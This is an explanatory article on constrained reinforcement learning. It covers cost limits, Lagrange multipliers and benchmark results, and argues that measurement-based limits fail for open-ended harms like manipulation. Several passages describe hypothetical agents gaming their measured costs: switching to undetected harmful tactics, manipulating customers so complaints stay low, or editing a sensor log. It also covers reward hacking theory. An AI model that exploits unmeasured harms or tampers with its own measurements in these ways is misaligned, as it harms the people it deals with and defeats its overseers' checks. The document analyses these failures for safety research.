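# Measurable Physical Hazards and Open-Ended Harms: Where Cost Constraints Can Make AI Agents Safe

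## Cost constraints, measurable hazards and open-ended harms

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. An agent, which may be a robot's controller or a piece of software, acts, receives a numerical score for what happens, and changes its behaviour to score higher. A cost constraint adds a second number, a separate measurement of something dangerous, such as the torque on a joint or the temperature of a motor. The designer trains the agent to score well while keeping that number under a limit. Much of the work on the method concerns robots and other machines. Researchers disagree about how far it can be extended to harms such as manipulation or the gathering of power, for which no measuring instrument exists.

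A robot carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings (position, load, distance to the nearest obstacle) into motor commands. Its reward function gives it one point for each pallet it delivers. If the robot trains on this reward alone, it will tend to drive fast, because it can then deliver more pallets. So the designer adds a cost function that equals 1 at each time step when the robot is moving faster than the speed limit, and 0 otherwise. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of simulated training tasks, scores speeding in this way for simulated robots that earn more reward the faster they move.

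The designer can use the truck's rated speed, which its manufacturer specifies, as the speed limit. The international standard for driverless industrial trucks calls for a stop whenever a truck exceeds that speed, according to *ISO 3691-4:2023*, a summary from the American National Standards Institute.

### The constrained problem

A Markov decision process describes the world as a set of states and actions, in which the present state and the chosen action fix the probabilities of the next state. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject. In its usual form the problem is

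$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,m.$$

Here π is the policy, s and a are the state and action at time t, r is the reward, each c is a cost and each d is the limit on that cost. 𝔼 is an average over many runs, since the traffic on the warehouse floor differs from shift to shift. Many papers also give progressively less weight to later terms in each sum. For the warehouse robot, the goal is to deliver as many pallets per shift as possible while keeping the average number of time steps above the speed limit at or below d.

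The designer has to supply the cost, the limit and the kind of constraint. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constraints as the main formalism for keeping agents safe while they learn, and introduced a set of simulated tasks called Safety Gym. The software returns a cost at every step but sets no limit, because the three researchers thought the system's designer should choose it.

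Writing the cost takes judgement even for plain mechanical dangers. To have a computer check that a robot never fell over, *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) defined "fallen" as having more than five of the wheel joints higher than the hip joints. Its limit on leg swing was easier to state, at 2.0 radians per second for the hip joint. The shape of the cost also matters, because a cost of 0 or 1 treats a robot slightly over the speed limit like one at double the limit, whereas a cost that grows with the excess separates the two. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer set of simulated tasks, used a 0-or-1 cost for speed and a growing cost for a robot that rises above a permitted height.

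Tomilin and colleagues describe a limit on expected total cost as the most widely adopted kind of constraint. A policy can meet this limit on average and still far exceed it in some runs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with a cost of zero in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. The average is 10, well within a limit of 25, but one run in ten reaches four times the limit. They propose looking at the average cost of the worst tenth of runs, which is 100 in this example.

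A designer can instead limit a probability, for instance by requiring that no more than one shift in a hundred contain any collision. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), who trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, point out that this is not equivalent to limiting the average total. The chance of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping the expected number at or below 0.01 guarantees a chance of at most 1 per cent. By contrast, a robot that misbehaves in one shift out of a thousand, for 200 consecutive steps, has only a 0.1 per cent chance of an unsafe shift, but its expected number of unsafe steps per shift is 0.2, twenty times the limit of 0.01.

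The strictest kind of constraint applies at every step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) includes a version whose limit changes over time, as a speed limit does along a road. Warehouse trucks have had such limits. Under the 2020 edition of the truck standard, since replaced, a truck with more than half a metre of clearance on every side could travel at its rated speed while its person-detection system was active, and at 0.3 metres per second while that system was muted (TÜV Rheinland, *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles*, 2021).

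Wachi and colleagues also show how to turn a limit on a total into a limit on each step, so that the agent may never use up more than what remains of its budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly computes a threshold for each action from the remaining budget and time, because a policy can meet its budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions.

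The right kind of constraint depends on how the harm occurs. Gearbox wear adds up, so a limit on the total suits it. But a motor winding that burns out at a certain temperature will do so even after hours of running cool. For such cases, *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the highest cost in a run. Wachi and colleagues note that policies under constraints that must hold with certainty are usually safer but usually earn less reward.

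### How a Lagrange multiplier enforces a limit

The most common way to turn a cost limit into something a training algorithm can optimise is to use a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the cost that changes during training. The agent maximises its reward minus the multiplier times the cost. After each round of practice, the algorithm compares the average cost with the limit. It raises the multiplier in proportion to any excess, or lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost was under the limit.

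Suppose the warehouse robot starts with a multiplier of zero and spends 300 steps of each shift above the speed limit, when the constraint allows an average of 25. The multiplier rises with each round. Once it reaches 0.1, ten steps of speeding cancel the point for one pallet, so speeding raises the score only where it saves a lot of time. The multiplier keeps rising until the average falls to 25. Successful training will therefore tend to produce a robot that speeds for close to 25 steps per shift, because driving more cautiously would lose pallets without raising the score.

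The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) calls the multiplier a learned price and gives an example in which it reverses a decision. A drone that relays network traffic can either move to a crowded spot or hover. Moving raises its expected reward by 5.2 and its expected cost, a count of late messages, by 1.4. Hovering raises them by 2.8 and 0.2. On reward alone, the drone should move. With a multiplier of 4, it should hover, because moving scores 5.2 − 4 × 1.4 = −0.4 and hovering scores 2.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 2.0.

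At any moment in training, the multiplier works like a fixed penalty subtracted from the reward. But training adjusts the multiplier to meet the limit, whereas a designer who uses a fixed penalty has to guess its size. Ray and colleagues observe that nobody can check beforehand which penalty corresponds to the safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent is unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A limit is also easier to discuss because it is stated in its own units. A warehouse manager can have a sensible opinion about a limit in metres per second, but hardly any opinion about how many pallets a near miss is worth.

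The multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so the method accepts some violations during training. It also tends to overshoot, making the agent too cautious and then not cautious enough. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses control engineering to damp these swings, making the multiplier respond to the current excess and its rate of change as well as the accumulated excess. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller for the same problem, tested only in simulation. Tetteh and Fleming point out that the usual update depends only on the average cost, so two policies with the same average move the multiplier equally, however bad one policy's worst runs are.

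For these reasons Bista warns against mistaking the method for a hard safety filter, a separate mechanism that blocks or corrects dangerous actions as they happen. The stop in the truck standard is such a safeguard because it depends on the truck's speed at that moment, regardless of what the policy has learned.

### What makes a hazard measurable

These methods all take the cost as given. Mathematically, c can be any function of states and actions, and Ray and colleagues call the range of constraints that cost functions can express "quite vast". But training requires computing the cost, and a function that designers can write down may not correspond to anything they can measure. A danger counts as a measurable hazard when it meets four conditions.

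1. A reading tracks the harm in the situations that the agent can reach.
2. There is an agreed limit on the reading.
3. The reading comes in time to act on.
4. The agent cannot lower the reading without lowering the harm.

The warehouse robot's speed meets these conditions reasonably well. Speed tracks the danger to people only for a given load, because a truck full of bricks hits harder than an empty one at the same speed. A sensor that counts wheel turns will also give a wrong reading when the wheels slip on a wet floor. The limit is the manufacturer's rated speed, and readings arrive many times a second, soon enough for the robot to brake. The robot can lower the reading only by slowing down, as long as its policy can't influence the sensor or the software that calculates the speed.

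That proviso shows why the conditions apply to a hazard and an agent together. A thermometer that works for an agent that controls a fan may be useless for one that can also edit the temperature log. An agent that can do more can reach more situations, which makes the first and fourth conditions harder to meet.

An open-ended harm can take forms that nobody can list in advance, and no available measurement tracks its severity. Many dangers fall between measurable hazards and open-ended harms. For example, a radiation worker's film badge tracks the dose, which has a legal limit, but if the laboratory develops the badge once a month, the reading comes too late to prevent an overdose. Faster instruments can fix that delay, but they would not help with a harm for which nobody knows what to measure.

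### Physical and measurable are different distinctions

Physical dangers can be measurable or not, and so can social dangers. Bista comes close to equating the physical with the measurable when turning from robots to language models, where the safety boundary is "partly social rather than purely physical".

| | Measurable | Not measurable |
|---|---|---|
| **Physical** | A motor overheats | A robot serves peanuts to an allergic guest |
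| **Not physical** | An agent spends past an account's cap | An agent manipulates a customer |

Motor temperature is easy to constrain. A sensor in the winding measures the heat that destroys the insulation, the manufacturer publishes a maximum, and the temperature generally rises slowly enough for a controller to reduce power in time. Unless the agent can tamper with the sensor, it can lower the reading only by letting the motor cool.

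A household robot that serves peanuts to an allergic guest can cause fatal physical harm while its force, speed and temperature readings all stay normal, because the danger depends on the guest's allergy. A sensor that detected the allergic reaction would do so too late. A designer who knows about the allergy can write a rule against serving peanuts, but other households will have different dangers, and nobody can write rules for all of them in advance. Avoiding such dangers takes common sense about what objects and situations mean, which researchers call semantic safety.

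A spending cap involves no physical danger, and it may be the cleanest of the four constraints. The account's running total is the quantity the owner wants to limit, the owner sets the cap, and the bank can refuse a payment before any money leaves. The cap stops working if the agent can pay from another account, so it again depends on what the agent can reach.

Manipulation has none of the features that make a hazard measurable. No measurement tracks it, since the same sentence may inform one listener and exploit another. People disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and the damage may come to light only months later, if at all. A company might use the number of complaints as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the harm. But a skilfully manipulated customer does not complain, so an agent could reduce complaints by manipulating customers more skilfully.

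In 2019, Ray and colleagues listed measurable physical hazards and open-ended harms together as examples of safety concerns: robots and self-driving vehicles should not injure people, systems that manage power grids should not damage infrastructure, question-answering systems should not mislead people about medical emergencies, and recommender systems should not expose users to psychologically harmful or extremist content. They proposed constraints as the main formalism for all of these concerns, and acknowledged the objection that constraints may only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost.

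Grid operators can measure voltage and line temperature, and they have limits for both. A cost for misleading medical answers, however, would require judging what is true and how a frightened reader will act on it, and a cost for harmful recommendations would require agreement on what counts as harmful. The tasks in Safety Gym test only hazards that are easy to measure, such as touching a fragile object or entering a forbidden area, for which the simulator computes the cost exactly. A robot that serves dinner to guests can cause both kinds of harm, because limits on speed and force can keep it from striking a guest but don't affect what food it serves.

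## When limiting a measurement limits the harm

Ray and colleagues based their case for constraints on safety engineering. Engineers make a system safe by keeping it out of circumstances that lead to harm, and a limit on a cost expresses that requirement directly. A fixed penalty is hard to set in advance, and it doesn't account for harm during training. Even if the finished robot is safe, it may have done a lot of damage while learning.

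Safety requirements also tend to have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. For example, a robot arm that stays two metres from the nearest person gains no useful safety by staying ten metres away. A constrained problem sets the cost limit at this point, and an agent below the limit can optimize for the task alone. A fixed penalty still applies to any remaining cost, so the arm may give up useful work to move from two metres to ten.

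### Stating behaviour as a rate

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) measured how hard it is to find the right penalties by trial and error. With the games company Ubisoft, they trained a video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, staying off lava 99 per cent of the time and having energy left 99 per cent of the time. For each requirement they tried seven penalty weights, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward.

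With the marker requirement alone, every weight produced a compliant character, and many also navigated well. When the researchers added the lava requirement, only two of the 49 combinations of weights produced a character that met both requirements and navigated well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a more experienced designer would search more selectively, but the number of combinations still multiplies with each new requirement.

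They replaced the penalties with a 0-or-1 cost for each behaviour. The average of such a cost is the share of time steps on which the behaviour occurs, so the designer can write the limit as a rate, such as "on lava at most 1 per cent of the time". Other researchers had to train an unconstrained agent to learn the typical size of the cost before they could choose a limit, a step that rates make unnecessary.

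The character learned to meet each requirement when given one at a time. When given five at once, it met them all but stopped pursuing the goal. Using constraints had removed the need to search for weights, but the researchers had to make part of the task a constraint too. They solved the problem by requiring the character to reach its goal in 99 per cent of episodes.

All of this took place in a game, where the software can detect exactly when a character is standing on lava. Roy and colleagues chose simple costs partly because any cost function can be used in a constrained problem, and a badly designed cost can still lead to behaviour nobody foresaw.

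### The objection and the reply

That risk is the basis of the main objection to constraints, which Ray and colleagues report in their own paper. Researchers who work on alignment, the problem of getting an agent to do what its user intends, worry chiefly about reward functions that look correct but are not. A constrained agent still needs a reward function, and the designer can also get its cost functions wrong. On this view, constraints only move the alignment problem around. In their Stanford lecture *Aligning Reinforcement Learning Systems with Human Intent*, Deng and Rivera use the term "constraint hacking" for the resulting failure, in which unsafe conditions emerge that the constraints do not capture. Spizzirri (2026) gives a philosophical version of the objection in *The Specification Trap*, arguing that methods with several objectives merely postpone weighing one value against another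 until the agent has to act.

Ray and colleagues reply that constraints are compatible with the methods that alignment researchers favour. If a program can learn a reward function from human judgments, it can learn a cost function the same way. They also conjecture that costs would be easier to learn separately and would transfer better between tasks. For example, a cost for striking a person applies whichever product is being assembled, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another. Their experiments did not test this conjecture because they used handwritten costs.

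The reply addresses where a cost function comes from, but not what happens when it is wrong, whether a person wrote it or a program learned it. The mathematics of the Lagrange multiplier gives a fairly definite answer to that question.

### Why errors in the cost carry over

Write R(π) for the average reward of a policy π, C(π) for its average cost and d for the limit. Let π* be the best policy that respects the limit. For any multiplier λ of zero or more, give each policy the score

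$$L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big).$$

The cost of π* is at most d, so the subtracted term is zero or negative, and π* scores at least R(π*). *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proved that if some policy keeps the cost strictly below d, then at the right multiplier, λ*, the highest score of any policy is exactly R(π*). So no policy outscores π*. The term λ*d is the same for every policy, so π* also maximises R(π) − λ*C(π), which is the average of an ordinary reward function, r − λ*c.

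The proof relies on the agent being able to mix policies. If it tosses a coin before each run to choose between two policies, its average reward and cost lie halfway between theirs. The achievable combinations therefore form a convex region on a graph of reward against cost, so a straight line with slope λ* can touch the region at π* without cutting through it.

A perfectly trained constrained agent thus behaves like an agent that maximises a single reward function with the cost built in. If the reward and cost functions both omit a harm, so does the combined function. Whatever researchers know about agents that exploit faulty rewards therefore applies to this agent.

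The equivalence holds in only one direction. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that patrols three regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in the remaining one. It can do this by choosing at random between the two moves available in each region. This patrol maximises the combined reward only when the weights reward all three regions equally. But with those weights every policy maximises it, including one that settles permanently in a single region and so fails the time requirements.

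Even a designer who knew the ideal multiplier could not just use it as a fixed weight on the cost and train an ordinary agent. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the same mathematics, concludes that constrained problems are "genuinely different" from ordinary ones. A constraint controls how much cost the agent incurs, which a fixed weight may fail to do, but it doesn't change what counts as a cost.

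### One sensor and two tactics

Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort to divide between two tactics, x and y. Each unit of x earns a reward of 1.2, and each unit of y earns 1. Each unit of either tactic does one unit of harm, but the sensor detects only x. For example, the agent might be selling something. Tactic x could be making false claims, which a fact-checking program catches, and tactic y could be making misleading omissions, which the program misses.

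Without a constraint, the agent puts all its effort into x because x yields a higher reward. The designer then limits measured harm to 2. The table shows what the agent does in this case and in three variations.

| | Effort on x | Effort on y | Reward | Measured harm | True harm | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 0 | 12 | 10 | 10 | – |
| Limit of 2 on x | 2 | 8 | 10.4 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
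| Same limit, y twice as harmful | 2 | 8 | 10.4 | 2 | 18 | 0.2 |
| Same limit, y harmless | 2 | 8 | 10.4 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Same limit, y unavailable | 2 | 0 | 2.4 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |

The limit cuts measured harm by 80 per cent in every case, as the designer specified. But true harm stays at 10 if y is as bad as x, and rises to 18 if y is twice as bad. In that last case, a stricter limit would raise true harm further, because each unit of effort the agent moves from x to y adds a unit of harm. A limit of zero would bring true harm to 20.

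The multiplier is the reward the agent would gain if the designer raised the limit by one unit. While y is available, the agent would use the extra allowance to move one unit of effort from y to x, for a gain of 0.2. When y is unavailable, that effort would otherwise be idle, so the gain is the full 1.2. A low multiplier therefore shows that the agent has found a good substitute for the limited tactic, but not whether the substitute is safe. The three rows with a multiplier of 0.2 have the same reward and the same measured harm, so the designer couldn't tell from the training records which of them describes the world.

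The tie that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe also occurs in this example. With a fixed penalty of 0.2 on x, both tactics earn 1 per unit, so the agent has no reason to prefer one division of its effort over another. If the penalty is slightly smaller, the agent puts all its effort into x, and if it is slightly larger, all of it goes into y.

Learning the cost from people's judgments would help if they could recognise y as harmful. If they notice only x, the program will learn a cost only for x.

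A limit on a measurement does limit the harm when the measurement puts a ceiling on the harm. Let H(π) be the true harm of a policy, and suppose that for some fixed numbers a and b

$$H(\pi)\le a\,C(\pi)+b$$

for every policy that the agent can reach. Then any policy that keeps its cost within d does at most ad + b of harm. When y is unavailable, a = 1 and b = 0 will do, and a limit of 2 guarantees a harm of at most 2. When y is available and as harmful as x, a policy that uses only y has a measured cost of zero and a harm of 10. So b must be at least 10, and the guarantee is no better than having no constraint.

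The ceiling can hold even if the sensor is inaccurate. If the sensor always reads double or sometimes raises a false alarm, the agent loses some reward, but people are just as safe. The danger comes from policies that do a lot of harm while the sensor reading is low.

Economists know this kind of substitution from contracts in which one party, the principal, cannot fully observe what the other, the agent, does. An agent whose pay depends on measurable results may pursue them at the expense of what the principal wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) links such contracts to faulty reward functions, citing 1991 work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom.

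### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about this kind of loss. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for a shared resource, so past some point, raising one requires lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot an objective that includes some of the attributes but omits at least one, and the robot pursues that objective for as long as improvement is possible.

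If the robot's world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher.

That need not be a disaster, since the floor might be quite tolerable, but the main theorem gives the conditions under which it is. Roughly, a big enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. Then, for any bad outcome one names, fully pursuing the objective leads to one at least as bad. The first condition holds, for example, when the attributes contribute separately to both the person's welfare and the use of the resource, and each further unit of an attribute adds less welfare relative to the resource it uses.

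The paper's example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their sum is the total value, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. A balanced system can score 5 on each, for a total of 20. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement raises each to about 7.1 while the other two fall to zero, for a total of about 14.1. The designers chose revenue because it is easy to measure, and left out well-being because it is extremely hard to measure.

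The result is also relevant to constraints, because the constrained agent maximises a single combined objective too. A limit protects the attribute it covers. But the agent has a reason to use up any omitted attribute, meaning one that appears in neither the reward nor a cost, wherever doing so frees resources for something that counts towards its objective. In the example with two tactics, effort is the shared resource and freedom from the harm of y is the omitted attribute. The harm in that example is bounded because the agent has only ten units of effort.

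The theorem assumes that the objective never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can secure steady improvement by revising the objective as the robot works, each time including the attributes that currently matter most to them. The robot must act slowly compared with the people correcting it and leave them free to make corrections. It must also never waste resources, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when that helps one in its objective. If the robot might waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case guarantee.

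Designers already revise constraints in this way. A company that discovers tactic y can build a sensor for it and set a second limit. If the agent then switches to tactic z, the company has to discover that too. Revision works if the list of tactics is short, or if people find new tactics faster than the agent does.

### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the agent optimises without end. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, drop that assumption and ask when improvement on a proxy could ever make things worse. They call two reward functions hackable, for a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

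$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

Here J₁ is a policy's average total reward under the proxy, and J₂ is its average total under the true reward. Switching from π to π′ would then improve the proxy score but lower the true reward.

In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because switching from one set of clean rooms to another never raises the proxy reward while lowering the value to the owner.

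The second proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot could also clean a room with some probability, a worse policy could score higher on the proxy. For example, a policy that always cleans the attic and nothing else scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. A policy that cleans the attic nine times out of ten and always cleans the kitchen scores 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

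Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If an agent can adjust its action probabilities slightly in every direction, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. When two such sums rank policies differently, some small shift in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are close to the best on the proxy doesn't help, because they also leave room for small shifts. But if the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

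The theorem applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, and its definition of safety is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if its only fault is giving a low score to an excellent policy that the agent would never have found, such as a dishwashing agent solving climate change, an example from Skalse and colleagues. They stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive and argues that it would be better to set a threshold for the true reward and count only results below it as hacking.

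Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to prevent hacking by restricting the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, and they list constrained reinforcement learning as a possible alternative to plain reward maximisation. A cost limit restricts the set of policies, but the theorem still applies if some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit. Small changes to that policy also stay below the limit, so the agent can still adjust its behaviour in every direction, and a reward that differs from what people want is still hackable among the allowed policies.

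Protecting against a particular hazard requires much less than an unhackable proxy. The cost only has to set an upper bound on the harm, even if it doesn't rank policies correctly.

### A torque limit and a limit on manipulation

A limit on the torque at a robot's knee, meant to protect the gearbox, fails the strict test of Skalse and colleagues because, of two low-torque policies, the one with slightly lower torque may wear the gears slightly more, perhaps by reversing direction more often. That hardly matters, because wear is small for both. Torque would be a seriously misleading measure of harm only if a policy broke the gearbox at low torque, and the robot has few ways of doing that. For a sales agent with a limit on customer complaints, complaints are a seriously misleading measure when the agent manipulates customers skilfully, which raises sales without raising complaints. Both measurements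 are hackable, but only the sales agent has a strong incentive to exploit the fault.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that the objective omits an attribute the designer cares about, and this assumption separates the two cases more clearly. Torque loads the gear teeth directly, so a cost on torque covers most of the harm the designer has in mind. A robot with a sensor on only one knee could shift the load to another leg, just as the agent in the example shifts from x to y. But a four-legged robot with three motors in each leg has twelve joints, and the designer can limit all of them. The designer can't list every form of manipulation, however. An agent that may not make false claims can still use flattery, false urgency or selective omission, and an agent that talks to millions of people can discover tactics that have no name yet.

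The theorem also requires competition for a shared resource. The robot works through the same shaft whose torque the sensor measures, so it has little to gain by damaging the gears in some other way. But a sales agent gets a limited amount of a customer's attention, and explaining the product's drawbacks leaves less of it for selling. The agent's reward therefore conflicts directly with the customer's understanding, which no sensor measures.

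The model assumes that people always want more of every attribute and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very far. Neither assumption fits the gearbox well. Once torque is below the rated limit, reducing it further at most extends the gearbox's life, and the worst outcome for the gearbox itself is having to buy a new one. (If the robot falls on someone when the gearbox fails, that is a separate harm and needs its own constraint.) There is no recognised level of manipulation below which further reductions stop mattering. A victim can lose a lifetime's savings, and total losses grow with the number of people the agent talks to.

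No real agent optimises as completely as the theorem assumes. The assumption becomes more accurate as agents improve, though more so for manipulation than for torque. A better-trained robot still has the same twelve joints and motors, whereas a more capable language model has more ways to influence people.

The assumption of a fixed objective does not hold for the gearbox, which helps the designer. A technician who opens the gearbox after a month and finds more wear than expected can lower the limit. A company can revise a limit on complaints just as easily, but it will see no reason to if manipulated customers do not complain.

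## Simulated robots with exact cost signals

A physics simulator tracks the position of every object in it, so it can report each collision exactly and immediately. Researchers who train robots in simulation can therefore define harm as whatever the simulator reports, which makes the cost a perfect measure of harm. They can then study enforcement separately, testing whether a training method keeps the agent within the limit when the cost is correct and how much the constraint reduces the agent's reward.

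### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym with three simulated robots. Point slides around on a flat surface, Car steers with two driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs with three controls per leg. Depending on the task, a robot must reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box into a series of goal areas. Three robots, three tasks and two densities of hazards make 18 constrained environments. The hazards are forbidden circles on the floor, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects that the robot must not touch. The software rearranges the layout at the start of each episode so that a robot can't succeed by memorising a route.

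Each time step with an unsafe interaction incurred a cost of 1. The limit was an average total cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode, which allows unsafe interactions in 2.5 per cent of steps. Ray and colleagues used two standard training algorithms, PPO and TRPO, first with no constraint and then with a Lagrange multiplier. They also tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which recalculates the penalty from scratch at each update instead of adjusting the previous one. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, relative to unconstrained PPO.

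| Method | Reward per episode | Excess cost | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

Excess cost is the amount by which the trained agent exceeds the limit. If unconstrained PPO had a cost of 125, it would be 100 over the limit of 25, and a score of 0.026 would mean being 2.6 over. The Lagrangian methods came very close to the limit but earned only a quarter to a third of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but also more than half of the excess cost. This contradicted the 2017 paper by Achiam and others that introduced CPO, and Ray and colleagues attributed the failure to approximation errors in the algorithm.

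The averages obscure a near-total failure on Doggo, the four-legged robot. Unconstrained PPO taught Doggo to walk and reach its goals. PPO-Lagrangian kept 0.0 of unconstrained PPO's reward and TRPO-Lagrangian kept 0.054. Both held the cost close to the limit, but a robot that barely moves rarely hits anything. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that meets the limit above any agent that exceeds it, so a motionless Doggo within the limit ranks above a useful one that slightly exceeds it. The researchers wrote in OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), that the hardest environments might be too difficult for the techniques of the time.

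Over the whole of training, the Lagrangian agents incurred about a quarter of the unconstrained agent's cost (last column of the table). Ray and colleagues point out that algorithms of this type, which don't store past experience, have to keep running into hazards to learn about them. Those collisions are harmless in a simulator but could do damage if a robot were trained outside one.

### Camera images and zero tolerance

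The Safety Gym robots sense hazards through a simulated range-finder that reports each kind of object separately. In *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), the agent must also recognise hazards by sight. The six tasks run on the engine of the video game Doom, and the agent sees only what a player would see, in 160-by-120-pixel images. The costs are exact and many are graded. When the agent climbs down into a cave, for example, a drop of up to 96 units is harmless and each further unit removes a tenth of a health point, so a drop of 196 units has a cost of 10.

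Constraining the agent reduced its reward much more in some tasks than in others. In the cave, the unconstrained agent jumped straight to the bottom, for a reward of 243 and a cost of 476. An agent trained with the version of the multiplier damped to reduce swings took the winding path down, for a reward of 232 and a cost of 44, which is about 5 per cent less reward and nine tenths less cost. In another task, the agent fires rockets at moving targets with neutral bystanders nearby. The same method reduced the cost from 41 to 5 in that task, but the reward fell from 79 to 43, because a rocket that hits its target can also kill a bystander next to it.

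Some of the lost reward was due to poor visual perception. When the researchers recoloured the images so that each kind of object had a single flat colour, the reward in one task rose by 21 per cent at a similar cost. Adding depth information for every pixel raised the reward in the cave by 34 per cent. In all of these experiments, the game engine calculated the cost exactly, regardless of how well the agent perceived its surroundings. A real robot whose only sensor is a camera would have to work out the cost from the same images it uses to choose its actions.

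Tomilin and colleagues also tried a cost limit of zero, where the first violation ends the episode or wipes out the agent's progress. Such a limit might suit the control of a nuclear reactor. On the easiest level, PPO-Lagrangian earned an average reward of 1.15 or less in five of the six tasks, where unconstrained PPO earned between 3.7 and 18. The constrained agents had learned to do almost nothing, yet their average cost was still above zero in four of those five tasks. In the sixth task, the cave, PPO-Lagrangian learned to reach the bottom without a fall and earned 194, while unconstrained PPO earned 38 because its first leap ended the episode.

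An agent that learns by trial and error needs to make some errors, and a cost limit of zero makes the penalty for each one prohibitive. Tomilin and colleagues suggest starting with a generous limit and gradually lowering it to zero. They did not test this, though they did test gradually increasing the difficulty under an ordinary limit. In a task where the agent collects medical supplies and avoids harmful items, training on the easy levels first nearly tripled the reward on the hardest level, from 6.7 to 18.8, while the cost stayed close to 5.

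### Five kinds of constraint

CRAX returned to simulated physics with a wider range of constraints. Tomilin and colleagues used five kinds:

- **Hazards.** A walking robot pays more the deeper its foot lands in a forbidden zone.
- **Speed.** A robot pays whenever it moves too fast.
- **Height.** A humanoid has to crouch as if under a low ceiling.
- **Contact.** A six-legged robot has to walk with two, three or four of its feet off the floor.
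- **Boundaries.** A robot that earns reward by circling has to stay inside an arena smaller than its ideal circle.

CRAX runs entirely on graphics processors. Its peak speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, on the three tasks compared. This speed let the researchers test seven constrained methods on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, and repeat most experiments ten times.

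No method was best in every combination of task and level. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit most reliably, in 96 per cent of the 24 combinations, including all of those at the two harder levels. But it earned the highest reward of any safe policy in only two combinations. P3O, which increases a penalty when the agent breaks the limit, did so in eight, but it met the limit in only 71 per cent. A designer who can't accept a violation might therefore prefer PPO-Lagrangian, while one who can test several policies and discard the unsafe ones might prefer P3O.

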